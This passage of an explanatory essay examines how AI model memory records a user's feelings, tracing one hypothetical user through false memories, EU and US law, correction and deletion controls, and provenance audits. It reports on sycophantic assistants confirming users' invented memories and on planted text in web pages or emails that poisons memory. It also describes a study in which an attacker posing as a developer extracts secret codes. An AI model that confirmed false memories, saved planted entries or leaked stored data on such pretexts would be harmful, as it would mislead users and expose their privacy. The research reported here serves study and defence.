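An assistant can also influence what Maya remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that chatbots can amplify false memories in witness interviews, much as the word "smashed" did in the broken-glass experiment.

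Maya could be more open to suggestion than a witness in an interview, because no film or second witness can show what she felt and the assistant appears to be consulting a record. "You were deeply resentful of your sister in March" sounds like something it looked up, although a model may have inferred it from one message. But people know their own families well, and Maya may simply tell the assistant that it's wrong. Experiments on witnesses can't show how often she would.

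An assistant that quotes Maya's message, with its date and the "lol", claims less than one that summarizes it, and lets her judge the claim herself. But quotations can also mislead. If the assistant retrieves four complaints about her sister and none of the affectionate remarks, Maya will get a false picture. She may find it harder to resist than a summary because she wrote every line.

False memories can also start with the user. Suppose Maya asks whether the assistant remembers a conversation she only half remembers, in which she said her sister had ruined Christmas. Hu and colleagues tested models on questions like this, which contained plausible but invented memories. GPT-4o mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting them with no memory system, 27 with a plain search of past dialogue, and 22 or 23 with the note-writing systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without memory and between 14 and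 17 with it.

The likely danger is a loop in which Maya makes a hesitant suggestion, the assistant confirms it, and she becomes more confident because an apparently independent record supports her. If the system then writes a note about the conversation, the invented Christmas may become part of her profile. If the assistant checked a verbatim record, it would at least see that Maya first raised the subject in June.

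### Where did this entry come from?

Besides their users' messages, assistants read web pages, shared documents and emails, any of which may contain text that someone wrote in the hope that the assistant would save it. If the attempt works, the false entry can affect conversations long after the page or email is gone. Whether the memory keeps exact words or emotional summaries affects how easily anyone could notice the false entry.

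| Format | What it can reveal about the origin of an entry |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Who supplied the text and when, if the system labels messages and documents |
| Transcript cut into chunks | The original wording, perhaps without the speaker or the document it came from |
| Session summary | Possibly that the user shared a document, if the model thought this worth mentioning |
| Extracted fact | Usually nothing beyond the claim itself |
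| Affective summary | Usually nothing, and the wording implies that the user was the source |

If a shared document led the assistant to save "feels that her sister takes advantage of her" about Maya, the entry would look just like the notes based on her own messages. Even Maya might wonder whether she had once said something like it.

Memory systems lose track of who said what even without an attack. Some of the notes that Zep wrote in the MIST tests were bare statements, such as a claim that redness can be an early sign of pressure damage, with no indication of whether the user or the assistant had made them. Bensal and colleagues labelled every message as the user's so that Mem0 would include the assistant's replies, and Mem0 often merged the two sides. In one note, Mem0 recorded that the user held conflicting views, when the assistant had disputed the user's claim. If a system can record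 the assistant's correction as the user's own opinion, it can do the same with a stranger's sentence.

Consolidation makes an entry's origin even harder to recover. Once a model has combined a planted entry with three real ones into "has a strained relationship with her sister", deleting the planted entry no longer removes its influence. A provenance link would help, but only if consolidation preserves it.

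Verbatim storage can also make manipulation easier, because it preserves a planted passage in full, including any wording meant to steer the assistant, and a later search can return that wording to the model. A summary may drop it. Keeping the exact text makes it easier to find out afterwards what happened, but the system still has to treat a sentence from a stranger's document differently from one that Maya typed.

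## How can a user correct a stored feeling?

Suppose that in June Maya opens her memory summary, finds the line "User harbours deep resentment toward her sister", and wants it corrected. The line is a claim about her, so if it is false, the company can delete it or replace it with something true. Her message from March records only what she typed, so it is accurate even if she was joking, lying or briefly in a bad mood.

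Changing the message would introduce an error. If the system turned "I'm so done with my sister" into "I was a bit annoyed with my sister", Maya would have a record of something she never wrote. It would be better to add a dated comment, such as "14 June: Maya says she was mostly joking", and have the system retrieve it with the message.

The same applies to lies. Suppose Maya once asked for help with an email telling her manager that she had food poisoning, when she was really at the beach. The transcript correctly shows what she asked for. But if a model extracted "had food poisoning in April" from it, that entry is false and should be deleted.

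| What the system stores | What could be wrong with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's message | Speech recognition misheard her, or the system credited her with a line from the assistant's draft | Restore the original; if she has only changed her mind about it, add a dated comment |
| "Said on 12 March that she was 'so done' with her sister" | The quotation or the date is wrong | Fix it from the transcript |
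| "Was annoyed with her sister on 12 March" | She felt something else | Replace it with her own account and the date she gave it |
| "Harbours deep resentment toward her sister" | It was never true, or it has stopped being true | Delete it, or add an end date |

If Maya resented her sister until they talked it over in May, adding an end date to the note would be enough, and deleting the note would lose something true. If she never resented her sister, an end date would make things worse by implying that she once did. Replacing the note with "does not resent her sister" isn't ideal either, because the model would still read the word "resent" whenever the system retrieved the note.

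### What Maya can ask for under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Under Article 15, Maya can ask a company whether it holds such information about her, get a copy, and find out why the company uses it and who receives it. The company normally has a month to answer.

Article 16 gives Maya two remedies, which fit the two formats fairly well. She can have inaccurate data corrected, which suits a false note about her. She can also have incomplete data completed, including by a supplementary statement, which is much like a dated comment next to her message. Whether data are incomplete depends on why the company holds them. A message kept so that Maya can reread it is complete as it stands, but if the assistant uses it to judge how she gets on with her sister, Maya could argue that it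 needs her explanation.

While Maya disputes a note's accuracy, Article 18 lets her demand that the company restrict its use of the note for long enough to check it. The company can check an address, but the only obvious way to check whether she resents her sister is to ask Maya.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Feelings are not on the list, so "harbours deep resentment" is probably ordinary personal data, whereas "has been depressed since March" concerns her health. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. So a note that Maya "cries most evenings and has stopped eating" might count as health data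 even without a diagnosis. The company would then need her explicit consent or one of a few other justifications.

Correcting a memory should also be easier than correcting a model. The lawyers Loomba and Leong point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that an assistant's memories usually sit in storage that the company can search, much like a conventional database. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend. If the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy and saves this, the GDPR's accuracy rules apply to the mistake.

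### Is an opinion about Maya her personal data?

A company might reply that "harbours deep resentment" is the system's opinion, not information about Maya. The Court of Justice has considered similar arguments twice. In *YS* (2014), three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an official's written analysis of their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not, partly because applicants can't check a legal analysis for accuracy and have it corrected as they can with facts about themselves.

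In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland failed an exam and asked for his script. This time the Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because opinions and assessments can be personal data if they relate to the person. A note about Maya's feelings looks much more like an examiner's comment than like a legal analysis, so she can almost certainly get a copy of it.

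Getting it changed may be harder. The Court said that a candidate can't use rectification to improve his answers after the exam, since wrong answers correctly show what he knew that day. Maya's transcript is protected from rewriting for much the same reason. The Court added that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if they didn't record what the examiner thought. Under that test, an assistant's note would be accurate as long as it recorded what the model inferred, even if the model was wrong about Maya. A court could reasonably refuse to apply the test to an assistant, because nobody appointed it to judge Maya's feelings as an examiner is appointed to judge a script, and because "harbours deep resentment" is worded as a fact.

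A ruling from March 2025, *Deldits*, is more encouraging. A transgender refugee in Hungary had asked the asylum authority to change his registered gender from female to male, and it refused because he hadn't proved he'd had surgery. The Court held that the authority must correct inaccurate data about gender identity, and that it could ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery. The case concerned a public register, not a mood, but the Court let a person correct an official record of something he was best placed to know.

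In September 2025, in a dispute between two EU bodies, the Court also said that people's opinions are closely linked to the people who hold them. Maya's "so done with my sister" is therefore information about Maya, and presumably about her sister too.

None of these cases involved an assistant's memory. In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protects people's data much better than it protects them from conclusions drawn from those data, and proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to show in advance that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant, and that the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. One message about a birthday would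 clearly be too little to support an inference of "deep resentment", but the right might not apply, because planning a family dinner might not count as an important decision. The proposal also isn't law.

### Why EU rules on emotion recognition seem to miss typed text

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety uses, and classes other emotion recognition as high-risk. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

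But Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The emotion ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion.

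These guidelines, published in February 2025, give software that judges the tone of an article as an example of what falls outside the ban. A profile of a person's feelings is quite different, but the same reasoning should apply because typed words aren't biometric data. If the assistant inferred Maya's anger from how fast she typed, however, it would be using biometric data.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Act doesn't specifically class language-based AI companions as high-risk, but one could fall into that class if its maker intended it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The European Commission (2026) used the same biometric definition in its July guidelines on the duty to inform people. A note that Maya "sounded angry" in a voice chat could therefore fall under rules that don't apply to a note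 that she "was angry" inferred from her typing. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the high-risk obligations will take effect later than planned under a May 2026 agreement.

Exempting text is odd if the concern is accuracy. The Act's preamble partly justifies the ban on the grounds that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which is equally true in text. There are better reasons to treat text differently. People choose their words more deliberately than their facial expressions, and any chatbot that understands language will pick up some emotion from it, so a rule that included text might cover nearly all chatbots. But on the Commission's reading, the ban would still let an office assistant infer from an employee's typed messages that she is unhappy with her manager.

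The GDPR still applies in such cases, even without biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 decision in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recordings of calls. The authority treated the data as ordinary personal data and found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles. The same principles would apply to text.

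### California and American health records

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest state law is California's, which, as Loomba and Leong note, gives people a right to correct personal information and counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone. The law lists psychological trends and attitudes among the things such a profile might reflect, and "harbours deep resentment" fits that description fairly well.

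American health law has a more detailed procedure for disagreements. Under HIPAA, a patient can ask a hospital or doctor to amend a record, and the provider can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete. The patient may then submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider may write a rebuttal. Later disclosures of the disputed entry must include both. This procedure would suit an assistant designed to keep both Maya's view and its own, although one disputed line could grow into several paragraphs about her sister.

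HIPAA generally doesn't cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot. Even in ChatGPT for Healthcare, the improved memory feature is off by default and isn't covered by the contract that HIPAA requires. OpenAI tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using that feature.

### Does an edit change the memory or only what Maya sees?

In ChatGPT's memory summary, Maya can type a correction into a text field, or highlight the line about resentment and correct it. She can also choose "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to her resentment without deleting the original source, in this case a chat.

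The summary is only a view of ChatGPT's underlying memories. OpenAI says users can update information about themselves from the summary, but doesn't explain whether an ordinary correction rewrites the underlying memory or adds an instruction on top. Maya's March chat also remains, so the background process could read it again in July and produce a similar note. In *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one ChatGPT user reported that nothing in the summary appeared to change after they used the field for questions and updates. A single report can't show how often this happens.

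ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, which some users can switch back to, is cruder but easier to correct. Entries are separate, so Maya can see whether one has gone, and some accounts have a version history. Similarly, she can open Claude's topic file about her sister and change the sentence herself. With either assistant, the original chats remain after the edit unless she deletes them too.

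A correction can also miss stored details that the company doesn't show the user. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) tested this in June and July 2026 with two invented people, each with 83 personal details such as age, diet and health. They mentioned the details to five assistants in ordinary conversations, without asking them to remember anything, and turned off the assistants' access to past chats. They then compared what the memory page showed with what the assistants revealed when asked.

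| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by "What do you remember about me?" | Revealed by questions about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | None | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | None | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Specific questions drew far more details out of ChatGPT than its memory page showed, while Claude's page showed as many details as specific questions did. These details were facts and events, not a model's notes about feelings, and the products have since changed; Gemini only got its memory summary in November. Still, asking an assistant what it remembers was a poor way to find out, especially with Claude.

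Maya would do better to test the correction by starting a new chat and asking for help with an invitation to her sister. If the draft is full of advice about managing her resentment, the assistant is still drawing on the old interpretation. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below a reply, which may help her find the chat that interpretation came from, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

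### Do people find and use the controls?

ChatGPT started 96% of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied and 95% of the 7,051 updates counted in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), so people rarely see a memory when the system writes it. They have to discover a mistake later and then work out how to fix it.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, watched 15 people try to manage a memory. Each received a fictional version of something they had once regretted telling an AI, sent it to a prototype assistant, and was told to assume they didn't want the information kept. Only three found the memory page. Seven typed a message asking the assistant to forget the information or stop retaining it, and two deleted the conversation.

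The participants were new to the prototype and were trying to remove information, not correct a feeling, so regular ChatGPT users might do better. Still, asking the assistant is a sensible thing to try, and it often left people unsure whether the request had worked. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant replied, "I don't believe it." Another deleted both the memory and the conversation to be safe, and still wondered whether the AI could use what was in them.

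People seem to want more control over an assistant's memory than they know how to exercise. Li (2025) interviewed 18 users for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. They wanted to review, edit and categorise memories, and to see how the assistant used the information it had inferred about them, but many had an incomplete idea of how memory worked.

People sometimes want to remove or block a memory rather than correct it. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots for support, six participants wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that it wouldn't come up again, while another wanted to keep everything. One participant suggested blocking some memories temporarily and reactivating them later, because people aren't always ready to revisit the same things. Maya might want to block an accurate note about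 a bad month until the autumn, since the note needs no correction and deleting it would be permanent.

Xu and colleagues tried to prevent unwanted memories instead of repairing them. They first asked 146 people about 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the answers into 15 categories. These included loneliness and shame, negative views of oneself, tensions with other people, and familiar concerns such as health and money. The survey can't show how common each concern is, because it covered only people who had already wanted something forgotten.

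FENCE lets users choose categories in advance and keeps any conversation that falls into them out of memory. In the same study of 15 people, 12 found its behaviour easier to understand than the ordinary controls, and the median trust score rose from 3 to 4, but it did not clearly reduce mental effort. Some participants also thought it blocked too much, since one sensitive remark could exclude a conversation containing months of unrelated material. One pointed out that a writer might want the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic history, even though it is sensitive.

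If Maya had protected her family conversations in this way, the assistant would not have stored her "deep resentment", but in May it would also have no record of why she might want a backup cake.

### Who should have the last word?

Maya's account of her own feelings should nearly always overrule the model's. She has evidence that it lacks, including years of birthdays and whatever she was thinking that evening. Wrongly rejecting her account would also do more harm than wrongly accepting it. She would have to deal with an assistant that treats her as a resentful person even after she objects, rather than one that is a little less perceptive about her family.

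The best objection is that people misremember their past feelings, and tend to make them match how they feel now. Maya's account in June of how she felt in March may well be wrong. That is a reason to record the date of her account, but not to prefer the model's guess, since Li, Zhou and colleagues found that models often misread feelings too.

Maya's authority doesn't extend to other people. If she edits her profile to include "always reasonable in family arguments" or "has a sister who never cared about anyone", the assistant should treat these as her opinions. Otherwise she could use the correction field to make the assistant flatter her, perhaps without meaning to.

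A harder case is a user who writes in March that she is afraid of her partner, and in June asks the assistant to replace this with "has a kind and supportive partner". She may have been exaggerating in March, or things may have improved. Her partner may also be sitting next to her or know her password. An assistant that still had her dated message could consider her earlier fear without insisting that she is afraid now. But keeping the message against her wishes could put her in danger if her partner reads it. No simple rule settles this. OpenAI allows for some such cases, since turning memory off doesn't stop what it calls limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

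In everyday cases, the assistant can disagree with Maya without storing the disagreement. If she says she isn't angry and then sends three furious messages about the cake, it can ask her about them in that conversation. It shouldn't add "denies resentment toward her sister" to her profile, because that would treat her correction as further evidence of resentment.

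## What does each format expose, and can it be deleted?

A verbatim transcript could settle a dispute about a feeling the assistant has recorded, but it also contains a lot that nobody needed to keep. Suppose Maya wants help with a reply and pastes in a family group chat in which her sister admits to being in debt. Her sister never agreed to this and probably doesn't know about it. A session summary might mention only that Maya wanted help with a reply. A verbatim record includes the sister's message for as long as the chat is stored, along with passing remarks and late-night questions that have no bearing on anything Maya will ask later.

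Nobody can tell in advance which details will matter months later or which could hurt someone if a stranger reads them.

### Staff who read chats

People who work for an AI company may read users' chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are.

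Removing names also has limits. Maya's message about the birthday contains no names, but her sister would recognise it at once.

### Deleted chats and the New York Times

A lawsuit can also force a company to keep chats that its users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to retain all its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for violations. OpenAI called the order an overreach that put its users' privacy at risk.

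The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named. So OpenAI may still have had to keep a copy of a chat deleted in Boston in July 2025, but not of one deleted in London.

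The news organisations also wanted to read the logs. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that 99.99% of the requested chats had nothing to do with the case. If that is right, only about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* describes how the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant chats and hand over only those. Wang thought OpenAI hadn't explained how users' privacy was at risk, since OpenAI would remove identifying details and a protective order covered the logs.

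A district judge upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so any one log was unlikely to be in the sample, but regular users have many logs. If the sample were drawn at random from 20 billion logs, someone with 500 logs would have about a 39% chance that at least one was included.

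In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs, among other things. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

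### Why a summary can be worse

Notes contain less text, but people can read them too. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI's contractors can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A contractor who opens Maya's recipe question might therefore also learn about her sister.

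A summary can also state a sensitive conclusion that the transcript only hints at. Suppose the sisters end up in court over their mother's will. A lawyer arguing that Maya resented her sister could quote "harbours deep resentment" from the memory profile. With only the transcripts, the lawyer would have to read months of chats and explain away the "lol".

Notes are also easy to move. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools that bring memories and chat history from other assistants into Gemini, including the user's "key preferences, relationships, and personal context". Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says that importing what matters takes one copy and paste and less than a minute. Anthropic's prompt instructs the old assistant not to summarise, group or omit entries, but *Import and export your memory from Claude* says users can change the prompt to leave out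 sensitive information.

Claude then extracts the key information and stores it as new entries. If Maya moved only her notes, "harbours deep resentment" would arrive, perhaps slightly reworded, without the message it came from. Gaertner points out that the pasted text in Google's demonstration is a self-described "durable synthesis" of someone's memories, although no person wrote it.

An assistant that can send email may pass on what it remembers. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of their five assistants that would complete such tasks by itself. Its emails disclosed the detail in question 31.9% of the time, and 59 of the 83 details about an invented person reached the recipient at least once, including a home address and a history of heavy drinking. The prompts were designed to provoke leaks, and Gemini had access to both its memories and past chats, so the test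 can't show which one the leaks came from.

In the same study, Jarin and colleagues asked the five assistants directly about each detail. The assistants disclosed it in 27.5% of answers when they had both chats and memories, and in 23.8% after the researchers deleted the chats. When tasks required the detail, the rate rose from 20.0% to 24.5% after the deletion. Deleting the chats but keeping the memories therefore did little to protect privacy, though some of the chats may not actually have been erased.

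### Secret codes in raw text and notes

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Workday, directly compared leakage from raw text and notes. The researchers hid three random codes in each of 500 histories from LongMemEval, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The system stored the user's raw turns, key personal facts or a one-sentence summary of each session. An attacker who could talk to the assistant but not open its store then tried to get the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the assistant remembered, or pretending to be a developer who needed a copy of the memory.

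The table shows how often the assistant revealed a code, averaged across retrieval of one, three and six stored items. The Llama test used only 100 histories.

| What the system stored | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw turns | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% | 24% |
| One-sentence summaries | 27% | 2% | 8% |

Storing key facts cut leakage by about 60%. It also lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly, from 57% to 52% for Gemma, from 59% to 54% for GPT-4o mini, and from 63% to 51% for Llama. Storing one-sentence summaries instead lowered each model's share by another two or three points.

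With raw turns, retrieving more text helped both the user and the attacker. As the number of items Gemma retrieved rose from one to three to six, its correct answers rose from 46% to 60% to 66%, and its leakage rose from 47% to 83% to 90%. With notes, leakage stayed flat because retrieval can't find a code that the notes left out. In a smaller test with longer histories, however, leakage from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as the system retrieved more.

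These results favour notes for protecting things like passwords and account numbers, but they are much weaker evidence about feelings. A model is unlikely to keep a random code in a summary, and Chen and colleagues counted a leak only if the assistant repeated the code exactly. In their test of ordinary facts, Gemma's recall of details that need exact wording fell from about 40% with raw turns to 32% with one-sentence summaries, while its recall of facts it could paraphrase hardly changed. So a summary would probably drop Maya's door code but keep her quarrel with her sister.

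### Deleting the message and leaving the note

Chen and colleagues also used 50 histories to test the effect of a request to forget. The table shows how often the attacker could still get a code from Gemma.

| Deletion method | Raw turns | Key facts | One-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| Remove the code from the original text only | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Remove it from the original text and the notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

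Where the system had written notes, cleaning only the original text did not reduce leakage. With key facts, GPT-4o mini leaked 20% of the time before cleaning and 22% after. Three methods of cleaning the notes each brought leakage to zero: rewriting them from the cleaned text, removing the code from every copy, and replacing it with a marker such as "redacted". With so few histories, the test could have missed a rare failure.

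A program can find every copy of a random code by searching for it, but it can't find every summary of a feeling this way, because "has a strained relationship" shares no words with "I'm so done". The table shows what might have to happen if Maya deletes her message from March.

| Stored item | What the model wrote it from | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The message's embedding | Her message | Delete it |
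| "Was annoyed with her sister on 12 March" | Her message | Delete it |
| "Has a strained relationship with her sister" | The note above and her question about seating | Write it again from the seating question alone, which probably leaves nothing to store |
| The memory summary that Maya sees | All her current notes | Write it again |
| A copy in another company's assistant | The exported notes | Tell Maya that it exists, since the first company can't delete it |

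To do this, a system has to record every item in the model's input when it wrote a note, including any the note doesn't mention. The "strained relationship" note depends on Maya's deleted message even if it refers only to the dinner, because the earlier note was in the model's input. The system also has to record where it sent copies. It can then follow these links from the deleted message through every later rewrite.

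A note based on several messages is the hardest to handle when one of them is deleted. If the other original messages still exist, the model can rebuild the note from those. A system that keeps only notes has to delete the whole note or keep some of what the deleted message contributed. It also has to stop the background process from recreating the note from a leftover copy.

Even with good links, deletion can miss items that reveal the deleted fact. *MemLeak* (2026) tested memories that combined text and images. Tracking where items came from cut leakage after deletion from 48.7% to 12.0%. The remaining leakage came from images that revealed the deleted fact but weren't linked to it. For example, a holiday photo might still reveal a trip after Maya deletes her messages about it. Having a model check the remaining images cut leakage to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21% of those images for removal.

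### What the assistants still knew two days later

Commercial assistants sometimes disclose details from chats and memories that users have deleted. Jarin and colleagues deleted all the chats and memories from their test accounts, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. In one version of the test, they had mentioned the details in ordinary conversation, and in the other they had pasted in text with phrases such as "remember this". The table shows the share of answers that still disclosed the detail.

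| Assistant | Ordinary conversation | Pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

ChatGPT had disclosed 35.0% and 45.5% when the chats were deleted but the memories remained, so deleting everything reduced its leakage much less than Maya would expect. After full deletion, it still revealed an invented user's bowel disease and estrangement from their parents. The researchers chose unusual details to rule out lucky guesses, though a detail like relationship status is easier to guess. Two days may also be too short a wait, since companies acknowledge that deletion takes time to reach all their systems.

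Ding and colleagues warn that people widely assume deletion is a solved problem when it isn't.

### What the right to erasure covers

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, Maya can have a company erase her personal data in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data, or when she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing it. The company must act without undue delay. The article doesn't mention summaries or embeddings, but it covers all her personal data, which almost certainly includes notes about her feelings. If she asked the company to delete both her message and the note "harbours deep resentment", deleting only the message would be hard to defend.

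The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for legal claims. When a company erases data, Article 19 requires it to tell anyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Maya pasted her notes into another assistant herself, she will probably have to ask that company separately to delete them.

Her sister also has rights over information about herself, including the debt. But she would first have to find out that the company has it, and the company might not be able to tell who "my sister" is.

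Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require functional deletion, meaning that an assistant can no longer retrieve the information or use it in later answers and actions. Companies could test for this by asking the assistant about the deleted information, much as the researchers did.

### Expiry dates, encryption and feelings that nobody stores

Storing text for less time limits what anyone can steal or demand. If Maya uses an assistant at a steady rate for three years and each transcript expires after 90 days, the store holds about 8% of what it would otherwise contain. Notes need expiry dates as well, or a note such as "harbours deep resentment" will outlast the only message that could show it was a joke. Courts can also override expiry dates, as the order in the New York Times case did by requiring OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted.

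If the company holds the key, encryption protects the store against someone who steals a copy, but not against a court order or a curious employee. If only Maya holds the key, the company can't read the stored text without her. The model still has to read some of that text to answer her, so that part is temporarily exposed unless the model runs on her own device. A separate key for each chat would make deletion easier, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy of that chat unreadable, including backups. Destroying the key wouldn't affect a note that the system had stored elsewhere.

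Storing transcripts on Maya's phone would keep them out of any bulk demand to the company. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the device and releasing only a disguised version when a task needs it. But Maya could lose the phone, or her sister could pick it up at the family dinner.

An assistant could also be designed not to store notes about feelings. Staff screens, exports and court files would then contain no ready-made conclusion about how the user felt, and there would be fewer copies to delete. Someone reading the transcript could still reach the same conclusion, but they would also see the "lol".

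## Can an interpretation be traced back to the user's words?

Suppose Maya asks the assistant in May to write her sister an invitation to the family dinner, and the draft includes the line "I know things have been tense between us". Maya sends it in a hurry. Her sister, who had no idea anything was wrong, is hurt, and Maya wants to know where the line came from.

To check whether an interpretation can be traced back to the user's words, someone can audit a harmful or mistaken reply. They look for the stored item that shaped the reply, then for what that item was based on, and judge whether that basis supported the item. Maya could do this herself, or an engineer or a regulator could. How much they can trace depends on what the system stored.

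### Auditing one bad invitation

If the system stores only transcripts, the auditor may be able to see in its log that it retrieved the message about the birthday. The auditor can then read the message, see the "lol" and conclude that it doesn't justify "tense between us". But the model interpreted the message as a sign of tension while writing the invitation and didn't save that interpretation. The auditor therefore has no faulty entry to delete, and the model could misread the message the same way in June.

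If the system stores only "User harbours deep resentment toward her sister", an auditor can easily identify that note as the likely cause of a problem. However, nobody can tell whether a model inferred it from one joke or from fifty angry messages. Maya can have the note deleted by saying it's wrong, but an engineer can't find out what went wrong when the system wrote it.

If the system keeps both formats and links each note to the words it is based on, the auditor can open the note, follow the link to 12 March and find one complaint, followed by a request for help with a text. That is far too little to support a claim about lasting resentment. The engineer can also follow links from the message to every other note based on it, and may find "has a strained relationship with her sister".

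An interpretation can be traced back to the user's words only if each rewrite of a note keeps the links from the version before. Ding and colleagues define provenance as an item's source, its time and the transformation that produced it, so a full record would also include which model wrote the note and what instructions it was given. An engineer could then check whether the same instructions had produced similar notes about thousands of other people.

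### What interviewers' notes leave out

People who interview children about suspected abuse also have to produce a record that others can check. In *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000) compared investigators' notes from 20 interviews in Israel with audio recordings. The notes, which were taken during the interviews and meant to be word for word, left out 57% of what the interviewers said and 25% of the relevant details the children gave.

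Lamb and colleagues also sorted the interviewers' prompts into four types, ranging from open invitations to suggestive questions. The notes matched only 44% of the children's details to the right type of prompt. The errors tended to make the questioning look more open than it had been, so a child could seem to have volunteered something she had said in answer to a narrow question.

An assistant's note can have the same fault. If the assistant asks Maya whether she resents her sister and she types "maybe a bit", the note "said she resents her sister a bit" is nearly accurate, but it omits that the assistant supplied the word "resents". A provenance link should therefore lead to the whole exchange, including the assistant's question.

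The investigators' notes were probably incomplete partly because they couldn't write fast enough. Cauchi, Powell and Hughes-Scholes (2010), in *A controlled analysis of professionals' contemporaneous notes of interviews*, had 107 experienced investigators take notes on interviews read aloud for 15 minutes at an average of 2.2 words a second, or about 2,000 words. The notes contained 61% of the details about abuse. Software can easily keep up with a typed chat, so these figures don't predict how much a model's summary would lose. They are more useful as a warning that a record everyone calls verbatim can be missing more than half of one side of the conversation.

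### Why courts wanted recordings

The Supreme Court of Alaska's *Stephan v. State* (1985) concerned two men, Donald Stephan and Malcolm Harris, who made incriminating statements at police stations. The police had a working recorder in the room both times but recorded only part of the questioning. The men and the officers disagreed about what happened during the rest, and the lower court believed the officers in both cases.

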